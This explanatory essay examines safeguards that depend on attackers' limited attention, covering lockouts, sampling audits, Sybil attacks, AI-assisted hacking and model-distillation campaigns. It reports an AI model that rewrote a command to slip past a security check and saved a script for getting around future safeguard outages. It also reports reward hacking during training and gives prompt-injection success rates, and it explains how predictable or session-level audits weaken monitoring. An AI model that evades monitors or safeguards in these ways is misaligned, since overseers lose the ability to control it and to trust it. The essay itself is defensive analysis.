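# Oversight designs that assume the adversary has limited attention

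## What it means for a safeguard to rely on limited attention

Police vary the hours of a patrol, tax offices audit a small share of returns, network administrators set out fake servers to catch intruders, and companies that run AI systems read a sample of what those systems do. These measures don't stop everything, but they work because an adversary can make only so many attempts, watch for only so long and study only so many targets. This attention limit comes from human time and effort, not from the safeguard's design, so software that makes attempts quick and easy can remove it without any visible change to the safeguard.

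The simplest example, from 1975, is a four-letter password on a shared computer that people used by typing at a terminal. There are 26^4 = 456,976 such passwords. Someone typing a guess every five seconds, without sleeping, would need 26 days to try them all, and few files on a shared machine were worth that effort. A computer that tests a million guesses a second needs less than half a second. Security engineers use the term "work factor" for the effort needed to defeat a safeguard compared with the resources of the likely attacker. The work factor of the same password can drop from large to trivial between one decade and the next.

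Passwords are unusual in that anyone can calculate how long it would take to try every possibility. Many other safeguards have no list of options to try. An intruder facing a sound access control may only be able to wait for a hardware fault or look for a programming error, and nobody can say with much confidence how long that takes. An estimate of the work factor, the effort needed to defeat the safeguard, then tends to rest on the assumption that nobody will bother to look hard enough.

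A limit on an adversary's attention is easy to confuse with limits on its computing power, knowledge or authority, but they are different. A password of twelve random letters would take the machine about three thousand years to guess, so its security depends on the adversary's computing power rather than its patience. The defender can estimate that power and outrun it by adding letters. Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography, concerns knowledge and requires a system to stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The four-letter password meets that requirement, since the only secret is the password itself, but it still depends on the adversary's limited attention. Authority is what the system permits the adversary to do. A clerk whose login does not permit issuing payments cannot issue one by asking ten thousand times, provided the permission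 check has no flaw.

In practice these limits reinforce each other. Anthropic's safety report for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an AI agent that reads it. The simulated attackers got many tries at scenarios they had trained on. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually have neither advantage, since they do not know the target deployment and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. That seems true of most attackers today. But the argument assumes that attackers don't know the design and can make only a few attempts, and an attacker who can rehearse on a private copy of the same product weakens both assumptions.

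### Attempts, observations, targets and waiting

Attention is really four quantities, and a safeguard may depend heavily on one of them and hardly at all on the others.

A password relies on an adversary making a limited number of attempts. A patrol whose route repeats every few weeks relies on limited observation, because a burglar who looks twice learns little but one who leaves a camera running can learn the route. Other safeguards rely on the adversary considering a limited number of targets, which protects whoever is not worth the trouble. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models on hacking tasks, calls the underlying assumption "attacker scarcity". Its example is a software company of fifty people that escapes expert intruders only because they have better things to attack. Manheim's *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* describes unpatched mail servers and toy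 drones as "secure by apathy".

Designers forget waiting more easily than the other quantities. A safeguard may be weak for an hour because guards are changing shifts, a certificate has lapsed, or somebody has switched off an alarm for maintenance. It is hard for a person to sit and watch for that hour, but a program can easily check every ten minutes for a year. An adversary can also substitute one quantity for another. A rate limit caps how many attempts one account or address may make in a given time, but the adversary can still use more accounts or wait.

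### Two formulas

Exhaustive probing means trying every option, or enough of them that a rare weakness will almost surely turn up. To estimate how many attempts this takes, suppose each attempt to defeat a safeguard succeeds with chance s. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − s)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. If s is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and 95% after three hundred. As a rule of thumb, 3/s attempts give a 95% chance, so a weakness that opens once in 10,000 tries takes about 30,000 tries to find with that probability. A person spending five minutes on each try would need 2,500 hours, while a program making three tries a second would need less than three hours.

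The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so each has the same chance of success whatever happened on the others. Password guessing breaks this assumption in the attacker's favour, because a sensible attacker never repeats a guess. An attacker who tries all 456,976 possible passwords is certain to succeed, but the formula with s = 1/456,976 gives a probability of only 63% for that many attempts.

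Repeated attacks on AI systems tend to succeed at least once less often than they would if the attempts were independent. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, relays figures for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, on which prompt injection succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within fifteen attempts, where independence predicts 38%. In a browser test of Claude Fable 5.1 with its extra safeguards off, Anthropic ran ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Of those 1,100 attempts, 29 (2.64%) succeeded. If the attempts were independent, about 26 scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 10 did.

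Successes cluster because some targets are much easier than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for a single target and checks it against attempts to get AI models to answer 159 harmful requests. The success rate on each request rises with more attempts about as the formula predicts, but the average over all the requests rises far more slowly because a minority are very resistant. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success against half the targets and a 0.01% chance against the other half, an average of about 2.5%. Applying the formula to that average predicts that 92% of the targets will have fallen after 100 attempts on each, but only 50% will have. Reaching 82% takes 10,000 attempts on each.

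Even the resistant targets have some s above zero, and s depends on the attacker as much as on the target. The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each against Claude Opus 5, with an older model taking over some of the requests. Only 2.68% of attempts succeeded, and 13 scenarios never broke. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version, for longer and on more varied attacks, which succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and broke all 40. Anthropic regards the set-up as highly permissive, since the attacker practised on the same scenarios used to score it. Even so, the 13 scenarios that resisted the first attacker were not safe from a stronger one.

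The other formula gives the overseer's chance of catching the adversary. Let p be the sampling rate, the fraction of actions that the overseer examines. If an adversary commits k bad acts, the overseer catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a sampling rate of 5%, that probability is 5% for one bad act, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. The algebra is the same as before, but repetition now helps the defender. Sampling therefore protects fairly well against repeated bad acts but poorly against an adversary who needs to act only once.

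Independence here means that each act gets its own audit draw, the random choice that decides whether the overseer examines it. If the overseer draws whole sessions instead, and all fifty bad acts fall within one session, the chance of discovery drops back to 5%. The formula also assumes that the examiner recognises every bad act they examine. If they miss half of them, the effective rate is 2.5%, and the chance of discovery over fifty acts is 72%. If the adversary can tell which acts the overseer will examine, the effective rate may be zero.

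The two formulas combine when failed attempts can expose the attacker. Suppose each try succeeds with chance s, and each failure leads to capture with chance p. An attacker with no limit on tries succeeds before capture with probability s/(s + p − sp), or about 17% when s = 1% and p = 5%. Unlimited tries therefore don't guarantee success if capture is final, but they do if the attacker can freely return under a new name.

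### How cryptography states its limit

Cryptographers write the adversary's limits into the theorem. A typical theorem states that no attacker who computes for time t and makes q queries succeeds with an advantage greater than e over plain guessing. A query is a request that the real system has to answer, for instance by encrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Earlier work had ignored queries because running time bounds them anyway. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) counts q separately from t because getting genuine answers out of the system is usually harder than computing on one's own machine.

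*Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, 2026), a draft for engineers, gives numerical limits for ciphers that both hide a message and detect tampering. One example sets the acceptable chance of a successful attack at 2^-50, about one in a thousand trillion, for messages of around 1,500 bytes under a single key. The common cipher AES-GCM can then protect 2^32.5 messages, roughly six billion. AES-CCM-8, which attaches only a short, 64-bit authentication tag to each message, allows just 2^13 (8,192) forgery attempts. Software can count the messages it protects and the forgeries it rejects, and change the key before either count reaches its limit. Some protocols close the connection at the first failure, so a forger gets only one try.

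The counter enforces that figure of 8,192 however persistent the attacker is, so it is not an attention limit. Günther also accounts separately for work that an attacker does offline, which no counter can record, and for an attacker content to break any one of many keys. The second account treats the number of targets considered as a variable.

A stated cap on use can also make a safeguard more practical. The existing US standard for one family of digital signatures, built to withstand quantum computers, allows 2^64 signatures per key, and its smallest signature takes 7,856 bytes. NIST, the US standards institute, has conceded that this is too large for many applications. Moody and Dang (2026), in *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases*, propose smaller signatures for jobs such as signing software, with a strict limit of 2^24, or about 16.8 million, per key that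 users must make sure they never exceed. A manufacturer who signs ten releases a day would take more than four thousand years to reach that limit, but an automated pipeline that signs a thousand files a second would take less than five hours. An operator who doesn't count signatures, on the assumption that nobody signs that many, makes the design rely on limited attention again.

The habit carries over to patrols, audits and the monitoring of AI systems, even where no one can prove a theorem. A reviewer can write down q, the number of attempts, observations, targets or hours of waiting that the safeguard is supposed to withstand, and then check whether the guarantee holds as q grows. The four-letter password fails by the time q reaches 456,976, while the short-tag cipher holds because the key changes before q gets too large. Writing down q is often the difficult part, because the designer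 never chose a number and an outsider has to reconstruct it from what seemed a normal amount of trouble for a person to take.

### Three kinds of automated adversary

An automated adversary is an opponent whose attempts take little human time. It can be a person using AI, an AI system under oversight, or a training process that rewards whatever scores well. These adversaries differ enough in aims, memory and resources used per attempt that a safeguard may work against one and fail against another.

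A person using AI still has ordinary criminal or political aims, remembers what worked, can sell it to others, and has reason to fear arrest, but needs less labour for each attack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. If that figure is accurate, the same staff can run five to ten intrusions with the labour one used to take. Human attention still limits the number of intrusions, but the limit is much higher. Each further percentage point of automation raises it by more than the one before, and going from 90% to 99% would multiply it by ten again.

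An AI system under oversight is usually just trying to finish its task. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use of Claude Fable 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. In one case, a malfunctioning security check was blocking the model's commands, and the model rewrote a routine command so that the check would not recognise it. A different safeguard stopped that attempt. Such attempts take almost no extra effort because they arise during work that somebody has asked for, and even a rate of 0.01% would produce a thousand of them in ten million responses. This adversary's weak point is memory, because a model often starts each session afresh. But that depends on how people deploy the model, so it is unreliable. During an outage of one safeguard, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script for getting around future outages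 and saved it as a reusable skill.

A training process has no aim. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, a grader (a person, program or model) scores the results, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt requires only computation. Training also changes the model, so a trick that scores well once becomes more likely on the next try. This means that s rises as n grows, and the first formula understates the danger. Deterrence works only if the grader notices the trick and marks it down. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some practice environments had inadvertently rewarded guessing credentials, and that related cheating had spread to environments held out of training. The company audited all the computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from future runs.

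## Ordinary targets that attackers used to ignore

Most internet users neglect basic security, yet few of them come to harm in any one year. The traditional account of an attack cannot explain this. In that account, one attacker, Mallory, tries every available attack on one defender, Alice, until one succeeds, so Alice is safe only if she blocks them all. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that this cannot be true of a whole population. When he wrote, the internet had about two billion users, so even two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers, would have had a thousand users each, and this shortage of attackers protected most people more than any security measure did.

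Herley divides attacks for money into scalable and targeted ones. The cost of a scalable attack hardly rises with the number of people it reaches. In a spam campaign, for example, the second million emails cost almost nothing. A targeted attack needs work on each victim, so its cost doubles when the number of victims doubles. Scalable attacks reach everybody, but they are conspicuous and attract both defenders and rival criminals. Most kinds of attack are targeted, because even one manual step per victim makes an attack targeted. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that a targeted attacker can make up for reaching fewer people only by choosing unusually valuable ones. Wealth is so concentrated that this excludes nearly everyone. By the paper's figures, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

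### Crime has to pay on average

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley explain how an attack can lose money even though profitable victims exist. Knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally let a thief into their bank account, but a thief who wants to live off this method has to find the names of many people's dogs, and most of those names won't open an account. If each name takes ten minutes to find, a million names take about 167,000 hours, or more than eighty years of full-time work, which costs far more than the names are worth.

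The attacker could do better by choosing victims well, and Herley calculates how accurate the choice must be. Let d be the share of people worth attacking, and T the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. When d is small, the attacker needs a visible sign at least T/d times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must succeed, the sign must be 500 times as common. Mammograms, after decades of research, flag women with cancer about 14.5 times as often as women without it. In this example, a test that good would let the attacker succeed about once in 700 attacks.

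A thief who gets into a bank account must still get the money out. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so thieves with stolen passwords need "mules", people who accept the reversible transfer and send the money on in a way that nobody can reverse. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the difficulty of recruiting mules, rather than of stealing passwords, limits the scale of this kind of theft.

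Herley therefore argues for leaving some defences out. If everyone must block every attack, partial effort earns no credit and there is no way to rank one threat above another. Billions of people would also have to spend time on attacks that will never reach them. Herley would have everyone defend against scalable attacks, and would expect more only from groups that criminals can identify and are clearly exploiting. He would ignore the threat of someone reading passwords over people's shoulders, since perhaps one target in 100,000 would be worth an attacker's effort.

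This was good advice given what attacks cost at the time, and Herley states the condition it depends on, which few designers do. If attacks cost nothing, he writes, the traditional model applies again and Alice can't neglect any defence. But the advice weakens well before the cost reaches zero. T is the cost of one attack divided by the gain from a success. With $50 of labour per attack and $1,000 per success, T is one in twenty. At ten cents per attack it is one in 10,000, the same as d in the example above, so an attacker who picks people at random breaks even. The attack is still targeted in Herley's sense, because attacking twice as many people still costs twice as much.

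### A program with 10,000 users

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply this accounting to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They value an attack as follows, where an exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Criminals have concentrated on popular software because an analyst has to understand a program before finding flaws in it, and that takes about as much work for a program with a thousand users as for one with a million. Obscure programs are usually easier to break, but not by enough to make up for having fewer users. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users takes more than a thousandth of the work needed for one with ten million.

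Suppose an exploit reaches one user in ten and earns $5 from each. Against a program with ten million users, it brings in $5 million, enough to pay for a $1 million team of experts. Against a program with 10,000 users, it brings in $5,000. If a specialist charges $20,000 to build the exploit, the attacker would lose $15,000 and will leave the program alone, however bad its code is. If software can build it for $500, the attacker makes $4,500. The smallest program worth attacking now has 1,000 users instead of 40,000, so the program with 10,000 users has become a target without any change to its code.

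Carlini and colleagues tried this on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, read the code of all 200 for $270 and flagged 54 as vulnerable. The researchers checked those by hand and confirmed 19, three of which had high-severity flaws. That comes to about $14 of computing per vulnerable extension, plus the hours of checking, and the researchers thought the total was still too expensive for criminals. They wrote to the developers, one of whom replied and fixed the flaw.

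AI can also raise the profit per victim. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands money for their return. Its operators treat all victims alike because reading each person's files would take too much labour. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the reading, using half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The older tool cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, so switching was worthwhile only for someone who valued a password at more than about 40 cents. People emailed passwords far more often in Enron's day than they do now, so the gap between the tools is more informative than the totals.

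The gap was much wider in some other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of the documents, the older tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth of its English total, while the model's count varied by no more than 6%. Speakers of those languages had some protection because nobody had written rules for searching their mail.

A stronger model read each employee's correspondence and correctly inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Doing this for the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars in 2025. Such prices fall fast. GPT-4o mini was better than the original GPT-4 at finding the passwords, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. Mistakes also matter less to a thief than to most users of AI. If a tenth of the attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that didn't exist, the thief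 loses about a tenth of the income.

### What a break-in cost by late 2026

In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues wrote that language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, but within a year they were. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations, most of them makers of widely used software. A month later, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older model.

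In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), Schneier complained that Anthropic had withheld the details and that almost none of the flaws had a fix, and he denied that Mythos was better at this work than other models. Anthropic has since published details of some findings, and security firms it engaged have confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. If Schneier is right about the other models, ordinary targets are worse off, because anyone can buy access to those models. But Glasswing's partners were searching some of the world's most important software, so their results are better evidence about the effort needed to find flaws than about programs that nobody looks at.

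The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured the cost of breaking into a whole network. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger controls than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April.

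The $168 figure comes from a test in which the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Attempts on real networks will often fail. But if one attempt in twenty succeeded at that price, each success would still cost only $3,360. For the fifty-person company in Irregular's example, the work factor depended largely on the value of an expert's time, and $3,360 buys little of that time.

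Customers of the public models do face the safeguards that the test left out, but people who use downloadable models can remove their safeguards. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks, and by mid-2026 it found that the gap had narrowed. It cautioned that the narrower gap did not show whether downloadable models would match the latest jumps in performance.

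### Little change in crime, then a rise

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels and found that AI had caused very little disruption. If attackers' limited attention had been protecting ordinary targets, cheap AI should have produced a wave of crime. Skilled criminals used chatbots to check code and look things up, as they had previously done with other websites. Beginners gained little because ready-made scripts already served them better. AI did make a difference in trades that were already highly automated, such as social-media bots, search-engine fraud and some romance scams. The guardrails on mainstream chatbots also seemed to prevent some harm.

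Hughes and colleagues offer an explanation close to Herley's. A criminal business depends on dull work such as administration, customer management and cashing out, and a tool that finds flaws does little for a gang that cannot move more money. In Carlini's formula, cutting the cost term achieves nothing if the profit per victim is close to zero. This seems to deserve more weight than warnings about AI and hacking usually give it. But the study covers underground forums and leaves out states and organised crime, and it dates from March 2026, before Mythos Preview. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* sums up the advice to industry as "don't panic yet", and describes companies and individuals adopting poorly secured AI systems as a nearer danger.

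*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Officials still saw no matching rise in early November, when the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a speech warning of weaknesses "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that none of the weaknesses involved was new, and that the tools made attackers faster and more persistent and let them work at greater scale and lower cost, but gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

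A few months of incident reports are not enough to establish how large the rise is or whether it will last. But familiar attacks are reaching more targets, as one would expect if limited attention were constraining attackers less. Many of the victims had probably been just as vulnerable for years.

### Exposing less and fixing more

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Reducing exposure is the more robust measure, because outsiders cannot attack a login page they cannot reach, however many attempts they can make. It is also inconvenient, since staff who work remotely need another way in, which the organisation then has to defend.

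Automated search is cheap for defenders too. At the rate Carlini and colleagues paid, a store that distributes 100,000 small extensions could scan them all for $135,000. The scan would flag about 27,000, and about 9,500 of those would be vulnerable. Someone would then have to check the 27,000 and find developers willing to repair the 9,500, but hardly any developers answered the researchers. The store's only real remedy for abandoned extensions may be to remove them.

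The same backlog has built up in better-maintained software. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November 2026 its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source programs, which volunteers often maintain. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, most without that outside review, and had patched 629. On 22 May, the totals were 1,596 reported and 97 patched, according to figures Openwall (2026) copied from Anthropic's dashboard. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports came. This estimate is rough because Anthropic misses some fixes and has since removed duplicates from its totals.

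Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That suggests money and authority are as scarce as skill, and that paying maintainers would help. Anthropic has said it will shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. Models can draft the patches, but a person usually has to check that they don't break anything else, because a hospital can't tolerate the one-in-ten failure rate that a thief can.

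Until a patch arrives, defenders can add layers of defence. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, is fairly hopeful about this. If an attempt has to pass m independent layers, and each fails with probability f, it succeeds with probability s = f^m. The earlier formula for repeated attempts then gives the chance that at least one succeeds. Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep that chance at about 0.1% over five attempts. Keeping it there over five million attempts takes 27 layers, so a millionfold increase in attempts requires fewer than three times as many layers.

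Twenty-seven independent layers are still a lot for a firm of fifty people, and f depends on the attacker as well as the defence. If a more skilful attacker raises it from 43% to 80%, ten layers let through 11% of attempts instead of about one in 4,600. Lohn also considers a more dangerous attacker, who learns to beat a layer every time after beating it once. Fifteen layers that each take about twenty attempts to break then last for fewer than 300 attempts. They can still hold if somebody is watching. If each attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker, and the defenders respond by removing the intruder and repairing every broken layer, the chance that even one of 100,000 such attackers gets through is below 5%. With nobody watching, as in the Zero Energy test, the layers only delay the break-in.

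## Limits on the number of attempts per account

Anyone who can reach a login page can try to guess an account's password or code. The usual defence is a lockout. After a few wrong guesses, the site refuses further attempts on that account, at least for a while.

Suppose a site asks for a six-digit code and allows five tries. There are a million possible codes, so a guesser has a 5 in a million chance of opening any one account, which is good protection for its owner. But an attacker who doesn't care which account opens can make five guesses at each of a million accounts. The chance that at least one opens is 1 − (1 − 0.000005)^1,000,000, or about 99.3%, and on average five will open. The lockout works as designed, since no account receives a sixth guess, but it doesn't limit the total number of guesses across accounts. Someone typing a guess every five seconds would need more than nine months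 to make all five million, while a program making 100 a second would need 14 hours.

Current US guidance allows many more than five tries. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), tells sites to disable a password or code generator after at most 100 consecutive failures on one account. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of restoring locked accounts. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a six-digit code has a one in 10,000 chance of success, and so needs only 50,000 accounts to have the same 99.3% chance of getting into at least one. Agencies may set lower limits, but with a limit of five the attacker just needs twenty times as many accounts.

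NIST also requires sites to reject common passwords. It advises banning enough of them to cover the guesses an attacker is likely to make before reaching the limit. This advice addresses guesses against a single account. If one user in 100,000 picks the same permitted password, an attacker who tries it once on each of a million accounts will open about ten.

An attacker can also benefit from waiting, because NIST's limit applies to consecutive failures and a successful login by the owner resets the count. If the owner logs in every day, a program can make 99 guesses a day without triggering the lockout. Over a year, it has about a 3.5% chance of guessing a six-digit code on that account, unless the site notices the pattern some other way.

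Attackers can also use lockouts to keep people out of their own accounts. The five million guesses that open about five accounts lock almost a million people out of theirs. CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, a copy of another NIST rule, says that most automatic lockouts are temporary for this reason. A related attack relies on the owner's attention running out before the attacker's. Some login systems send a request to the owner's phone, and attackers send so many that the owner eventually approves one to stop them. NIST no longer accepts systems in which the owner only has to compare two codes and approve, so the owner must now copy a code from one device to the other.

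Many sites also limit attempts per internet address. *Why You Need Account-Based Rate Limits*, a blog post by the security vendor Casco, cites an attack that spread 107.9 million login attempts over 91.3 million addresses. That is fewer than 1.2 attempts per address, so even a limit of two would have stopped very little. Casco recommends counting attempts by account instead, which stops an attacker who makes many guesses at a few accounts but not one who spreads guesses over a million accounts.

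### The cost of another identity

In a guessing attack, the accounts belong to the victims. Many other limits, such as those on messages, votes or free trials, apply to accounts that the attacker opens. An attacker can get around these limits by creating new identities, so their strength depends on how difficult or expensive that is.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the problem of one attacker posing as many members and proved how severe it is in systems with no central authority to verify identities. It opens with Judith Donath's remark that people can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Douceur replaces this attention limit with explicit assumptions about resources. Suppose a system makes each newcomer prove that it has computing power by solving a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power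 of the weakest honest member can then pose as 1,000 members.

Requiring a puzzle for each account limits how many identities one computer can register only if the system tests everyone at the same moment. Almost every real sign-up page tests newcomers as they arrive, so an attacker can solve one puzzle, register, and use the same computer for the next. If each puzzle takes a minute, one ordinary machine can register 1,440 identities a day for as long as its owner likes.

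Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If q vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker with q accepted identities can admit any number of fakes. Douceur concludes that large systems need an authority that ties identities to real people or machines. Some systems already rely on one implicitly. For example, a system that counts internet addresses relies on whoever assigns them, and Douceur warned that an unrelated change in how addresses are assigned could undermine the system.

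CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that ask a visitor to read warped letters or pick out traffic lights, are meant to make each sign-up take human effort. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve about 14,000 of them. On warped text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and got 50–84% right, while the best published program took under a second and got 99.8% right, so passing that test no longer shows human effort. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner and colleagues' program solved every image puzzle it was given by Google's widely used system.

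CAPTCHAs would be a weak limit even if programs couldn't solve them. At ten seconds each, one person could solve enough for 25,000 sign-ups in 69 hours, which is less than two weeks' work.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

AI companies limit how much each customer can use their models, which caps the output one person can collect. Competitors want much more output than that for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but anyone who can ask another company's model enough questions can distill it too.

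Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of copying abilities from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the copying with other customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

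The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a ban after the first thousand would usually have come too late. The next campaign Anthropic described was larger. In June it told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy customer might make. A cap of 13 a day would have halved the total but annoyed many honest customers, and the copiers could have made up the loss by doubling their accounts.

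These figures come from Anthropic, which is the accuser and has a commercial interest. TechInformed noted in February that none of the three developers had responded. In September, a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named the same developers, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' data, but they describe the same method. The copiers spread requests over several providers and routes so that nobody sees the whole campaign, and their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

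Other providers have reported attempts to extract the reasoning that their models write out before answering. Google identified one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models and says it recognised the attack in real time. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who had been manipulating its models into reproducing hidden reasoning since early July.

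Since a single request usually looks innocent, providers now look for groups of accounts. Anthropic found DeepSeek's accounts sharing payment methods and sending identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic also looks for variations on one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. OpenAI bans whole networks together, at a rate of thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's measures. These measures make copying slower and more expensive, but they don't limit the total number of attempts, because the copiers can learn which patterns gave them away.

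Another measure is to make each exchange less useful to someone copying the model. OpenAI shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. In a test that 新智元 describes, OpenAI trained two copies of one base model, the first on a stronger model's full reasoning and the second on the summaries and answers that customers see. The first generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks. Withholding the reasoning makes every exchange less useful to a copier, whether the exchanges come from one account or 25,000, but it also prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents the measure as one of several, alongside training, detection and enforcement.

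### Two papers a month

arXiv, the largest free repository of unreviewed research papers, shows the same problem without an attacker. Volunteers check each submission before it appears. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains for arXiv that there used to be an easily discernible "practical limit" on how fast anyone could produce papers, and that moderators restrained the few people who went far beyond it. The limit came from the effort of writing a paper, which AI tools have greatly reduced. Submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then two years to double again, to 40,363.

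On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three in progress at a time. It received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

A cap per person limits the total only if the number of people is also limited. At two papers each, October's total required at least 21,076 submitters, and nothing stops that number from growing. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to everyone who wrote it, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit, which breaks no rule.

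But the total may be the wrong test of this cap. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, which delayed other people's work by days or weeks. The cap could have cut that group's share while submissions from everybody else grew. One month's total can't show whether this happened, because nobody knows what October's total would have been without the cap.

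arXiv had already raised the cost of a new identity. An academic email address used to be enough to start submitting, but since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one. This is vouching with q = 1, so in principle one careless endorser could admit any number of newcomers. arXiv is in a better position than the systems Douceur studied, because it is a central authority and can bar people.

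Much of the burden of a cap falls on honest authors. Avasthi (2026), a scientist who opposes the cap, points out that rejected papers count towards it, and objects that the hours of volunteer moderators now determine how much science enters the record each month. The objection is fair, but without a cap moderators would still have too little time to read everything, and the resulting queue would delay careful authors as much as careless ones.

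### Limits that hold for any number of accounts

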